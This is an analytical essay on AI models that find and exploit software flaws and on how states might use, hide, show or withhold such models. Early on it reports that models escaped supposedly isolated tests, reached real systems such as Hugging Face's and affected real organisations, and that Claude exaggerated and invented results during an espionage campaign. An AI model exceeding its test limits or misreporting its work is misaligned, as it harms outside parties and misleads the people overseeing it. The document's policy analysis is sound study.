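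The Last Ones is easier than a real company's network because nobody defends it and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had been given access to the network.

Several accidents have since shown that models can get into real systems too. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. Anthropic found four cases in which its own models had broken into outside systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity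 incidents* (2026). AISI had a similar problem in 9 of its 43 runs with Mythos 5, when the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Woodward and Rogoyski object to describing the models that broke into Hugging Face as having "gone rogue", and blame OpenAI for removing safeguards without reliable isolation. That is a fair point about responsibility, but the break-in is still evidence of capability, because nobody had set up Hugging Face as an easy target. We can't calculate a success rate from these accidents, because there is no count of the systems that models tried and failed to enter.

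### Staying unnoticed

Spies need to stay undetected inside a network for months, and an attacker planning a surprise needs to get into position undetected. In March the NCSC judged that attacks by current models were noisy and fairly easy to detect. Irregular's September results suggest that this had not changed much. Astra succeeded on 52 per cent of Irregular's short evasion tasks and Sol on 51 per cent, although Astra was about twice as good as Sol at complete operations.

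A longer attack is more likely to be detected, because one careless step can expose the rest. If each of 32 steps independently had a 95 per cent chance of going unnoticed (a figure invented for illustration), the whole attack would go unnoticed only about one time in five. A fast attack may still succeed after being detected if the defenders cannot respond in time, so detection is a bigger handicap for espionage than for sudden sabotage.

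The best-documented real operation is the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, including exploring networks, collecting passwords and sorting the stolen data, while people stepped in at a few decision points. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source software, but the volume of work that a few operators could direct was new. Few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its work by hand.

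These results are poor by the standards of 2026, but the group was using a much weaker model than Mythos Preview or Astra. Anthropic caught the campaign because the attackers were using Anthropic's service, but a state that ran its own model on its own computers would risk detection only by its victims and by other intelligence services.

### Whether developers exaggerate

AI companies profit from looking powerful. Woodward and Rogoyski note that these companies carry heavy debts, depend on investors and compete through frequent announcements, some of which the pair class as "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt". Describing a model as too dangerous to sell is excellent publicity. Anthropic's April announcement was also hard to check, because Anthropic could not describe the more than 99 per cent of flaws that software makers had not yet fixed. Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic fingerprints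 of some of the withheld reports, so that outsiders can later verify that the reports existed at the time.

Anthropic had estimated that six to eighteen months would pass before a competitor released a model with similar hacking skills, but AISI published its GPT-5.5 result about three weeks later, as Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) pointed out. GPT-5.5 even did better than Mythos Preview on a range of shorter tasks. This parity is evidence against Anthropic's lead, not against the capability, though Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists it among the sceptics' arguments. There is more to worry about when two companies have a model that can take over a simulated network than when only one does.

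Outside tests mostly support the companies' claims about what their models can do. AISI and ExploitBench report every attempt, including the failures, so their results are not just selected successes. Some of the outside testing was not fully independent, since Lee and Brumley used Mythos Preview under an agreement with Anthropic, and Irregular worked with OpenAI. The accidents are more persuasive because no company would choose to break into someone else's servers for publicity. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, which it would have had little reason to do if it were exaggerating.

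### Hardened targets

Woodward and Rogoyski argued in August that AI exploits existing gaps faster but does not yet create access where an organisation's basic security is sound. A month later, OpenAI disclosed Astra's attack on the official release of a browser. This undermines their view, because the user of a fully updated browser has no further patch to install. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The browser exploit in its tests worked only because the testers had disabled the sandbox around web content, which a real attacker would have needed a second exploit to escape. The results may differ because OpenAI gave the model more time and help, or because the targets were different, but neither company has named its targets.

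A defended network also differs from a hardened program because people watch it for intruders and can disconnect machines. AISI announced in April that it would build simulations with active monitoring and live incident response. None of the scores on The Last Ones come from such conditions.

The one relevant result for infrastructure comes from AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the network and never reached the industrial controls. A month later, a newer version of the model completed the whole simulation in three of ten attempts. Real plants are less uniform than the simulation. Schneier and Lie expect models to be weakest on industrial controllers, medical devices and old embedded systems, because training data contain little code from such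 equipment. They add that an attacker who knows the equipment well could supply what the model lacks, and a state can hire engineers with that knowledge.

None of these tests used a military network. Armed forces run many of the same operating systems as civilians, so a zero-day in one of these systems could affect them too. But they also use specialised software that outsiders cannot easily obtain and test, and they keep some networks off the internet. A state that wanted to know whether its model could disable an opponent's air defences would have to build a copy of them from intelligence and test the model on it, and it would have strong reason to keep the result secret.

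## When a secret cyber capability is worth using, hiding or showing

A state whose AI model can break into hardened software can attack with the flaws the model finds, save them for a later crisis, or let opponents know what it has, hoping to deter them. The right choice depends mostly on how long a secret flaw keeps working and what an opponent can do after learning of it. It also depends on whether hacking helps the weaker side at all, as the idea of an assassin's mace assumes.

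### A weapon of the weak or of the strong

Western writers have argued over that assumption for two decades. Dossi's *On the Asymmetric Advantages of Cyberwarfare* traces the argument to three disputed premises.

The first dispute is over the cost of entry. Those who see hacking as a weapon of the weak think an effective attack needs only rudimentary equipment, most of it civilian technology. Their critics reply that only crude attacks are cheap. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's nuclear enrichment plant at Natanz, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Gartzke and Lindsay's *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016).

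The two sides also disagree about who is more exposed. Advanced countries run their armed forces, power grids and banks on networks, so they have more to lose. But they can also spend more on defence, and attacks planned for an orderly network often fail on a real one, where people break rules and make mistakes.

The last premise is that a cyberattack can achieve a strategic result without conventional force. Critics think it causes only temporary disruption, which conventional forces must then turn into a lasting gain. If they are right, hacking suits a strong country attacking a weak one, as when Russian troops entered Georgia in 2008 during a wave of cyberattacks that many attribute to Russia.

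Dossi read articles from 2009 to 2018 in *Guofang Keji*, a journal published by the PLA's National University of Defence Technology, and found that Chinese military authors agree with parts of both sides. They think entry is cheap, but that countries with more money and better technology still build much better capabilities. They describe American superiority in cyberspace as "absolute" and worry about China's dependence on foreign equipment. A 2014 article warned that China's four major banks used equipment from the American company Cisco in their data centres.

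The same authors consider the United States extremely vulnerable. One article argued that the attacks on Georgia had achieved little because so little of the country was online, and that similar attacks would do far more damage to a more advanced society. On the third premise, they expect hacking both to support ordinary operations and to work alone. An attacker that cut off electricity, water and communications might make the enemy give in with little or no fighting.

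These views are compatible because the authors distinguish general superiority from local superiority, an advantage limited to one conflict, place and time. China could be weaker overall and still disable an air defence network for the few hours that mattered. Dossi finds that a country needs two things to have an assassin's mace in this sense. It needs a breakthrough in a key technology, and it has to modernise its forces as a whole, because a couple of new weapons do not decide a war. Small states and terrorist groups could not meet these conditions. Dossi's quotations for the second condition come from another PLA journal, *China Military Science*, and all the articles give their authors' opinions, not official policy.

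Training a frontier AI model takes money and chips that few countries have, but running one to look for software flaws costs thousands of dollars. Whether the first premise holds therefore depends largely on who controls the weights. A closed model adds to the advantage of a country that was already strong, while an open-weight model gives much the same tool to anyone who can rent the hardware.

### The five tests applied to a model

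A hacking model easily meets the test of targeting something the stronger side depends on, but the state holding it usually runs the same software. Before exploiting a flaw, that state would have to protect its own copies, and a sudden wave of unexplained patches could warn the other side.

An AI hacking capability also meets the cost test, at least for a state that can take over a model that a company has already trained for its customers. Training its own model from scratch would cost a state much more, though still far less than a fleet of aircraft carriers.

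AI hacking can surprise opponents in the same way sea mines do. Opponents know that such models exist, but not which flaws a model has found in their systems. Surprise is most at risk during the long preparation inside the target's network, since the best models still get noticed about half the time in short tests.

Decisiveness is the hardest test for a secret cyber capability to pass. After the discovery of Stuxnet, Iran attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco and hit 30,000 of its workstations. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) reports that the clean-up was complete within four days and that the systems running critical infrastructure were unharmed because they were on isolated networks. Stuxnet disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Natanz and delayed Iran's nuclear programme by perhaps six months. With a better AI model, a state could hit many more targets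 at once, but a country that lost its electricity for a week would still have its missiles. An attack timed to cover an invasion could matter far more, which supports the critics' view that hacking works best alongside conventional force.

Exclusivity is the model's weakest point, because other developers catch up within weeks or months. A holder that expects to lose its lead soon has a reason to act early, but acting uses up some of its capability.

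### Now or later

Axelrod and Iliev built a mathematical model of this choice. Their decision-maker has one way into an opponent's computers, such as an exploit for an unknown flaw, and decides each year whether to use it. The decision-maker knows this year's stakes (*s*), but only the probability of each level of stakes in later years. The decision-maker sets a threshold (*T*) and uses the exploit whenever the stakes reach it.

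Persistence (*P*) is the chance that the exploit will still work next year if nobody uses it now. Stealth (*S*) is the chance that it will still work next year if it is used now. The discount (*w*) is the value of a gain next year as a fraction of the same gain today, so with *w* = 0.9, next year's gain is worth 90 per cent as much.

Let *V* be the value of owning the exploit. In a year when the stakes reach the threshold, the owner gains *G(T)*, the average of all stakes at or above *T*, and has a chance *S* of keeping an exploit that is worth *V* again next year. In any other year the owner gains nothing and keeps the exploit with chance *P*. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives

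V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + Pr(s < T) × wPV

*V* appears on both sides because an owner whose exploit survives faces the same decision again. Collecting the terms gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) ÷ [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

which is the formula in the paper. The best threshold is the one with the highest *V*.

Suppose that the stakes are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 with equal probability, like the roll of a die, that *w* is 0.9, and that using the exploit leaves an even chance of keeping it (*S* = 0.5). If the exploit is durable, with *P* = 0.9, and the threshold is 3, the owner acts in four years out of six and gains 4.5 on average. The top of the fraction is then 4/6 × 4.5 = 3, and the bottom is 1 − 0.81 + 4/6 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.43, so *V* is about 6.98. The other thresholds give these values:

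| Use the exploit when the stakes are at least | Value if P = 0.9 | Value if P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.36 | **6.36** |
| 2 | 6.80 | 6.06 |
| 3 | **6.98** | 5.45 |
| 4 | 6.76 | 4.55 |
| 5 | 5.91 | 3.33 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 1.82 |

With the durable exploit, the owner should ignore stakes of 1 and 2 and act on anything higher. When *P* is 0.5, an unused exploit is as likely to stop working as a used one, so waiting does not make it last longer and the owner should act at once. Axelrod and Iliev assume in their own table that stealth is always half of persistence, so its values differ slightly, but the best threshold at *P* = 0.9 is also 3.

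By the same equation, the exploit is worth using when today's stakes are greater than w(P − S)V, the future value that using it puts at risk. For the durable exploit, this is 0.9 × 0.4 × 6.98, or about 2.5. The owner has more reason to wait when persistence is greater and less when stealth is greater.

Waiting also makes sense when a few events matter far more than all the others, as in international politics. If the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, the owner of the durable exploit should wait for 16 or 32, and will use it on average in only one year out of three. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that a country should not judge its exposure by the attacks it sees in quiet years, because an opponent may be saving its best exploits for a war.

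They try the model on four cases. Stuxnet used four zero-days, any of which somebody else might have found, so its persistence was probably low. It was also stealthy, staying hidden for 17 months, and the stakes were high. Under the model, these conditions favour early use, which is apparently what happened. Their example of bad timing comes from trade. In 2010 China, which controlled 97 per cent of the world's exports of rare-earth materials, cut them off during a dispute with Japan over an arrested fishing captain. Japan released him within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China, so by using the threat in a fairly small dispute, China lost leverage that might have lasted for years.

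The model fits these cases only loosely. Axelrod and Iliev estimated persistence and stealth after the event, and when low persistence could not explain a hasty attack, they could attribute the haste to high stakes, as they did for the attack on Saudi Aramco. The model also has only one player, so it leaves out an opponent who might retaliate, or who might strike early for fear of being struck. It is more useful for working out whether a change in circumstances is a reason to act sooner or to wait than for predicting the date of an attack.

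### How long a secret flaw lasts

The two best-known estimates of how long flaws stay secret both date from 2017. One comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), the RAND study behind the 5.7 per cent estimate, which drew on rare access to a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after the flaw was discovered. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of flaw nor the kind of software made a clear difference, so a collector could not tell in advance which exploits would last.

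Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often two different parties reported the same flaw to a software maker. The rate was 12.7 per cent across more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, with 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for the Android phone system. These figures correct the paper's first version, which wrongly counted some duplicates that came from Google's automatic testing or from the same person reporting twice. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report.

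A state with a secret stock needs to know how often others secretly find the same flaws, and neither study measures exactly that. Herr and colleagues looked at flaws that people had chosen to report, while Ablon and Bogart counted a flaw as found by others only once it became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that critics of government secrecy worry more about a foreign intelligence service that finds the flaw and keeps it secret. Logan Brown, who ran a company that sells zero-days, also disagreed with the RAND figures. He told Motherboard, for *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, that in his experience zero-days lasted about one year on average and three at most.

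This disagreement affects when the owner should attack. A loss of 5.7 per cent a year means a persistence of 0.94, and an average life of 6.9 years means about 0.87 if the risk is the same every year. At either figure, the owner in the die example should wait for stakes of 3 or more. Brown's figure of one year would mean a persistence of about 0.37, and the owner should use the exploit immediately. Immediate use becomes the better choice when persistence falls below about 0.67, which means that more than a third of unused exploits stop working each year.

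AI should reduce persistence. Ablon and Bogart suggested that few secret flaws became public because people seeking flaws to exploit and people seeking flaws to report looked for different ones, using different methods. That separation weakens if both groups use similar models to search the same programs. The PHP flaws of 2026, which four organisations found within weeks, look like an example, at least where AI helped with the search. The Mythos Preview findings that Aisle reproduced with smaller models are a weaker example. These are individual cases that attracted attention, and nobody has measured how much different models' findings overlap on a large, fair sample of unknown flaws.

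A model's search involves a lot of luck, but this keeps the flaws it finds hidden only from a rival who searches less. If one run in a thousand finds a certain flaw, a rival who does a thousand runs on the same program has a 63 per cent chance of finding it. At the price Anthropic paid for its search of OpenBSD, a government could afford a thousand runs on every important program it uses.

But a flaw can stay useful after a rival rediscovers it. If the rival also keeps the flaw secret, the exploit still works, and both countries are exposed to each other without knowing it. If the rival reports the flaw, the exploit works until the target installs a patch. Persistence should therefore fall by less than the rise in rediscovery suggests. In 2014, Axelrod and Iliev expected that more effort spent on finding flaws would lead owners to use their exploits sooner and would make exploits cheaper,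 and AI makes both outcomes more likely.

### A stock that renews itself

The timing model assumes that an exploit is hard to replace. If the owner's AI model can find another flaw in the same target for a few thousand dollars, and does so before the next occasion to use it, the owner never loses much more than the cost of the replacement by using the exploit, rather than its whole future value. This lowers the threshold for using it, so an attack can be worthwhile even for modest gains.

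A state with only a few exploits has reason to save them for a war, as General Xin saved his best stroke, but a state whose model keeps finding more has less reason to wait and can spy or sabotage at any time. Axelrod and Iliev expected the supply of flaws to last because programmers constantly add new code. That is much less certain if defenders search the same code with equally good models.

An attack also uses up some things that the model cannot replace. An intruder may need months to reach the right computer inside a ministry or a power company, and a defender who discovers one intrusion may find the others and rebuild the network. Opponents also learn from the first big attack. A country that had lost its power grid to a hacking model would disconnect equipment, install patches it had put off and watch its networks more closely, much as China's customers looked for other suppliers after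 2010. A second attack would meet better defences even if every exploit were new.

The lead over other developers runs out whether or not the holder attacks. In the timing model's terms, a six-month lead over the next comparable AI model has very little persistence from one year to the next, which favours early use. The holder can escape this pressure to act early only by training better models as fast as its rivals do. A state that took one model from its developer and locked it up would own something that loses value quickly, much like the single exploit it was meant to improve on.

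### Hiding and deterring

A state might prefer to use the capability only to deter attacks. Green and Long (2017) explain in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* why this is difficult. Unlike a tank, some capabilities may stop working once an opponent understands them. A state that keeps such a capability secret deters nobody. If it only claims to have one, opponents may think it is bluffing, and if it proves the claim, they learn how to defend themselves.

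Gartzke and Lindsay contrast this with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union, a very secretive country, drove its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign military attachés and let American satellites look at its bases. It could do this safely because knowing about the missiles did not help anyone stop them. But a threat to hack a particular system, if detailed enough to be believed, gives the target enough information to patch or reconfigure that system. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyber operations are far better for "winning than warning".

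They are most worried about a crisis in which one nuclear power has secretly broken into the other's command system. The attacker stands firm because it believes the other side's missiles will not launch. The target, unaware of the intrusion, also stands firm, relying on a deterrent that may no longer work. Each side has good reason to expect the other to back down. The attacker could correct the target's mistake by revealing the intrusion, but would then lose its advantage.

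States do sometimes reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long argue that they are more likely to do so when they have something else that could do the same job and when the opponent could not easily respond. According to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s, CANOPY WING, for interfering with Soviet military communications, including the control of nuclear forces. It was hard to replace and fairly easy to counter, so Washington kept it secret. In 1983, after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepted radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying. The United States had other ways to listen, and changing procedures would have been slow and expensive for the Soviet air defence forces. In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long argue that other scholars had underestimated how often states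 in a long rivalry gain by revealing their capabilities.

A state can also show that a weapon works while hiding how it works. According to a former CIA officer, the United States fed Soviet spies false technical information about its stealth aircraft in the 1980s. Moscow knew that the aircraft existed, but in 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting them. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, makes the general point that a government can reveal what it can do and withhold the technical details. He also notes that total secrecy has a military drawback, because a force that never practises with a weapon in realistic conditions may use it badly.

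An AI model suits this kind of partial display much better than a single exploit does. Its holder can use it to break into a well-known product, publish that flaw once it is fixed and keep the others secret. Green and Long's two considerations both favour showing the model, because the published flaw is easy to replace and opponents who know that a dangerous model exists still have to find and fix thousands of flaws in their own systems. Anthropic convinced much of the world that it had such a model in roughly this way in April 2026, although it meant to get the flaws fixed and not to threaten anyone.

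The deterrent effect would be rather general. An opponent who has seen the model at work on a browser knows that the holder is skilled, but not whether its air defences or power stations would fail, so it can't weigh the threat against any particular demand. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that a reputation for skill can discourage serious attacks, and think the United States probably gained one when Stuxnet and the secrets leaked by Edward Snowden became public. To discourage the most destructive attacks, the United States also hints at a military response, and that threat does not depend on any secret flaw. But a display also shows competitors what is possible and gives their governments a reason to fund it.

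### A "cyber nuclear weapon"

China's best-known reply to Mythos came on 24 June 2026, less than three months after Anthropic announced it, when Zhou Hongyi spoke at a conference in Beijing. Zhou is the founder of the Chinese security company 360 and a member of China's top political advisory body. Shen (2026), in *Mutually assured disruption?*, reports that he likened Mythos to a "cyber nuclear weapon" and wanted China to have its own version, so that the two countries would deter each other as nuclear powers do. In a passage translated in The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*, he argued that there had never been a real nuclear war because both sides had the weapons.

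The comparison with nuclear deterrence partly holds. Deterrence needs weapons that survive a first strike, and a state can keep copies of a model's weights in so many places that an attacker could hardly destroy them all. The state would also need enough working chips and electricity to run the model after the strike, but it could have prepared exploits in advance.

The rest of the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. A nuclear power knows roughly what its opponent's missiles would do and cannot stop them all, whereas nobody knows what a hacking model would do to a country's networks, and defenders can reduce the damage by patching. A victim may also struggle to prove who attacked. Most importantly, China and the United States have both been capable hackers for many years, yet each still regularly accuses the other of breaking into its critical infrastructure. Mutual capability has not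 stopped the spying, though it may have helped to prevent something worse. Zhou himself said that Mythos had "democratised" cyberattacks, a description that does not fit nuclear weapons.

Zhou made a better argument about defence. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic had let more than 40 organisations use Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own systems, but had left China out. Zhou said American organisations could therefore scan Chinese software for flaws, while Chinese companies had no access to the model. This is a sound reason for China to want a comparable model. But a country that wants protection has to get the flaws fixed, and it can no longer use a fixed flaw against anyone who installs the patch. Zhou wanted both protection and an advantage in attack, and described AI that finds vulnerabilities as a national strategic asset for both purposes.

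Zhou also had products to present. AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), a Reuters report, describes two: Tulongfeng, which searches for vulnerabilities, and Yitianzhen, which automates defence. He admitted that Chinese models were 20 to 30 per cent behind in basic capability. He said 360 made up for this by combining models with its experts' knowledge, databases of known vulnerabilities and automatic tools, and that the result was equivalent to Mythos.

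Zhou gave thin evidence for this. According to 360, Tulongfeng had found 3,432 vulnerabilities, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, or about 3 per cent. The others may have been waiting for review, but Reuters could not verify any of the figures, and The Decoder noted the lack of independent tests. The count also doesn't show how serious the flaws are or whether the tool can build exploits for them, the skill that set Mythos Preview apart from earlier models. The approach is plausible, because good software around a weaker model can make up for some of its weakness, and Zhou's admission of a gap makes him more believable than a claim of full equality would have. But 360 sells security to companies and government bodies, so Zhou also had a commercial reason to tell them they face a nuclear-grade threat.

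## Why a state would keep such a model closed

Zhou's two aims, protection and an advantage in attack, both give a state reason to keep a hacking model closed. A state that mainly wants protection should still lend the model to as many trustworthy defenders as it can, whereas one that mainly wants to attack should keep it away from anyone who would use it to fix flaws.

Officials rarely explain such choices in public. For China, the motives are easiest to see in *China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 piece by the staff of the newsletter ChinaTalk. It presents three fictional scenarios in which a Chinese company builds a model equal to Mythos. In the first, the company publishes the weights at once. In the second, the government gives selected ministries and companies early access. In the third, the state keeps the real model and the public gets a weakened one. The scenarios are outsiders' guesses,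 but they set out what different actors in Beijing would want.

### Two reasons that serve attack

Publishing the weights would give rivals the same capability, which matters only if they lack it. The United States would gain little from a Chinese model as good as Mythos Preview, since American companies have built better ones, but China would lose its advantage over everyone else. ChinaTalk suggests that Beijing believes it is ahead of every country in hacking except the United States. In the scenario where the state keeps the model, it avoids the well-prepared Americans and attacks smaller countries and European technology firms. The second-best model can still be worth hiding from countries that have none, until someone else publishes a comparable one.

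A state that hacks also has to worry about software makers fixing the flaws it uses. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, reports the cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that if companies use AI to search their own code continuously, they may fix so many flaws that governments run short of usable ones. The shortage would hurt both spies and police forces that buy hacking tools to open encrypted phones.

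Microsoft's experience supports Green. In April 2026 alone, Mythos Preview found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's widely used collaboration software, according to a ProPublica story by Renee Dudley and Doris Burke that Techdirt republished.

But withholding a model protects a state's stock of flaws only if software makers have no other model as good. Microsoft already had Mythos Preview, so China could not have saved its SharePoint exploits by hiding a model. Withholding works better against small software firms and others that no American developer has invited to use its model. The number of bugs found can also overstate what a spy loses. Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox with Mythos, but only three warranted an entry in the public register, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026).

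### Four reasons that serve protection

A state that has not yet patched its own networks would expose them to attack by publishing the model. ChinaTalk describes China's state-owned companies as notoriously bad at security, and in the early-access scenario, ministries and the national electricity company use the model before anyone else. Secrecy helps only if someone uses the delay to fix the networks. Utilities that never get the model, or that get long lists of flaws and install no patches, are just as exposed when the delay ends. This reason also weakens as networks are patched, so it supports a delay better than a permanent ban.

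Releasing the model would also give its hacking capability to criminals and domestic opponents. ChinaTalk describes a hypothetical in which security officials worry that Xinjiang separatists and Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, could rent cloud computers and hack as well as the police do. The hardware is too expensive for amateurs but not for a well-funded criminal gang. Keeping the model closed does not stop these groups if they can download a good substitute. A government may also count peaceful dissidents among its enemies, in which case secrecy protects the government more than the public.

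Since nobody can recall published weights, a government that is unsure about a model may prefer to wait before releasing it. Waiting is useful as long as officials are learning things such as how quickly hospitals install patches or what attackers do with weaker models. If they collect no evidence, they will face the same decision a year later with an older model. Waiting also gains them little once another developer has published an equivalent model.

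Finally, officials have their own careers to protect. An official who approves a model's release will be blamed if an attacker uses it to shut down a power grid, but will get no credit if it makes thousands of companies slightly more productive. One of ChinaTalk's writers describes the benefits of publication as diffuse and the harms as concentrated in a "paranoid security state". In the early-access scenario, bureaucrats told to evaluate a model before releasing it just keep evaluating. This explains why a state might keep a model closed, but doesn't show that it should. The incentive can also reverse if leaders start to blame officials for falling behind. In the same scenario, a growing American lead persuades them to release a version with strong safeguards.

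### What the state would gain from publishing it

Publishing a model's weights for free can win market share, but it earns nothing by itself, and any cloud company can then sell access to the model. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report that treats Chinese AI as a threat to the United States, describes at least seven Chinese developers that publish weights and sell access at prices meant to undercut American competitors. ChinaTalk expects that many more companies would switch to a cheap Chinese model if it were as good as the best American ones. Nvidia can profit from free models because they increase demand for its chips. The leading Chinese developers have no such second product, so the government might have to pay them to keep publishing.

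Wide use may also give China more influence over technical standards, the shared rules that let different companies' products work together. Remler notes that Chinese guidelines set a target of "at least 20" international standards. He also expects countries that depend on Chinese AI to become easier to pressure, but this is doubtful for open-weight models, because Beijing could not switch them off in a dispute and many users could replace them with modest effort.

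A state that keeps a model like Mythos Preview to itself also denies its own companies a very good coding tool, which is a strong argument against secrecy. ChinaTalk expects China's industry ministry to make this argument. However, companies could get most of the benefit from a hosted service with safeguards, so productivity is a weaker argument for publishing the weights.

China's diplomats would value the goodwill from releasing the model openly. Xi praised openness at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and countries that cannot afford to train a frontier model have good reason to welcome a free one. But China might lose that goodwill if investigators traced an attack on a foreign hospital to a Chinese model.

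The last reason, defence by many independent users, depends most on open weights. A programme for selected users protects only the organisations that the developer knows and trusts. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can search their own code without asking permission or showing it to a foreign supplier. The publishing state also benefits, because its networks run much of the software that these users repair. But defenders must get fixes installed before attackers exploit the same flaws. Microsoft had the model, money and engineers, yet could not patch bugs as fast as Mythos found them, and a volunteer project could easily do worse.

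### How states decide about a single flaw

Governments have long faced a smaller version of this choice when their hackers find a software flaw and they must decide whether to keep it secret or tell the software's maker. The United States makes this decision through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" are the competing interests of different agencies. In *After the Flood*, written with Jason Healey, Daniel (2026) recalls that the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs much of American electronic spying, found some flaws so dangerous that its own hackers wanted to tell the maker.

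The White House published the charter for the process in November 2017. By then, the government had lost control of classified hacking tools, which others used in large attacks in the United States and abroad (The Washington Times, 2017). Under the charter, an agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it for review, with a proposal to disclose it or keep it secret. Other agencies, including the departments of defence, commerce and homeland security, then have a few days to object. If they can't agree, a board decides, by majority vote if necessary. The government tells the maker about the flaws it decides to disclose, and each year it reviews the ones it keeps secret.

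The agencies consider how widely people use the software, how much damage the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it and whether users would install a patch. They weigh this against the flaw's value for spying, policing and war, and consider the effects on American companies and allies. Spies lose some tools through this process. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes the claim that "we have given up some really exquisite capabilities". Outsiders cannot check how often that happens, because the deliberations are secret. The charter also allows exemptions for flaws that the government obtained under a confidentiality agreement with a supplier or a foreign partner.

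American officials use the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for a flaw that seems safe to keep secret because other countries can't exploit it. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of a weakness in encryption that an attacker could exploit only with acres of supercomputers. If no other country has those computers, keeping the flaw secret doesn't leave anyone open to attack by others. A flaw may also be NOBUS because exploiting it requires a stolen key, access to a particular cable or extremely rare skill. Judging a flaw to be NOBUS is risky because rivals hide their abilities too, and AI makes it riskier when skill is the only barrier.

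China's rules give the state early knowledge of new security flaws. Since September 2021, makers of hardware and software have had to report any flaw they learn of in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) lists the other duties: makers must promptly assess and repair the flaw, and researchers may not normally publish it before the maker has acted, and may not give an undisclosed flaw to anyone abroad except the maker. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still lists these rules as current Chinese law.

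According to Duan and Xie, the two-day duty applies only to makers, and the rules merely encourage other finders to report. Regulators seem to be stricter in practice. In 2021 they suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because it had failed to report a flaw in Log4j, a free program that Alibaba did not make. In *Sleight of hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) take the case as a sign that finders must also report flaws in other companies' code.

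Cary and Del Rosso also found that the industry ministry shares the reports with the police ministry and the national computer emergency centre. The centre's partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, so spies may learn of a flaw before a patch exists. The Ministry of State Security also has its own database, to which 151 companies must submit flaws. From the membership requirements, Cary and Del Rosso calculate that these companies provide at least 1,955 flaws a year, including at least 141 critical ones.

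The evidence that Chinese spies use reported flaws is fairly strong. Recorded Future's *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, based on research from 2017, found signs that the ministry assessed serious flaws for use in its own operations before its database published them. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the US congressional commission USCC, states that the ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government. The number of industrial-control flaws that the emergency centre publishes also fell, from a few hundred a year in 2018–2020 to ten in 2022, but this is weaker evidence. Officials may be keeping flaws secret, or the centre may be waiting for patches, as the rules require.

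The system can help defenders too. If Chinese security companies can read the reports, which Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm, they can start detecting attacks on a flaw before the vendor has fixed it. But a central store of unpatched flaws is worth stealing. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, warned in The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* that countries copying the Chinese rule would create a "treasure trove" for their adversaries.

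### When the secret is a model

China was interested in automated flaw-finding long before Mythos. In 2017 it began a series of government-backed contests for tools that find, patch and exploit flaws automatically, which *Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, 2021) describes as useful for both attack and defence. That year the chief executive of 360, Zhou's company, said software flaws were "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China". Cary and Del Rosso found that he also called the automated technology an "assassin's mace". He was talking about a tool that finds flaws, so this is a much closer precedent for the hacking model than the missiles and mines.

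The procedures for disclosing single flaws do not carry over easily to a model. Reporting a flaw lets it be fixed, so that eventually no one can exploit it, whereas publishing a model gives more people the means to attack. Someone can therefore believe that governments should disclose every flaw and still consistently oppose publishing the model that found them.

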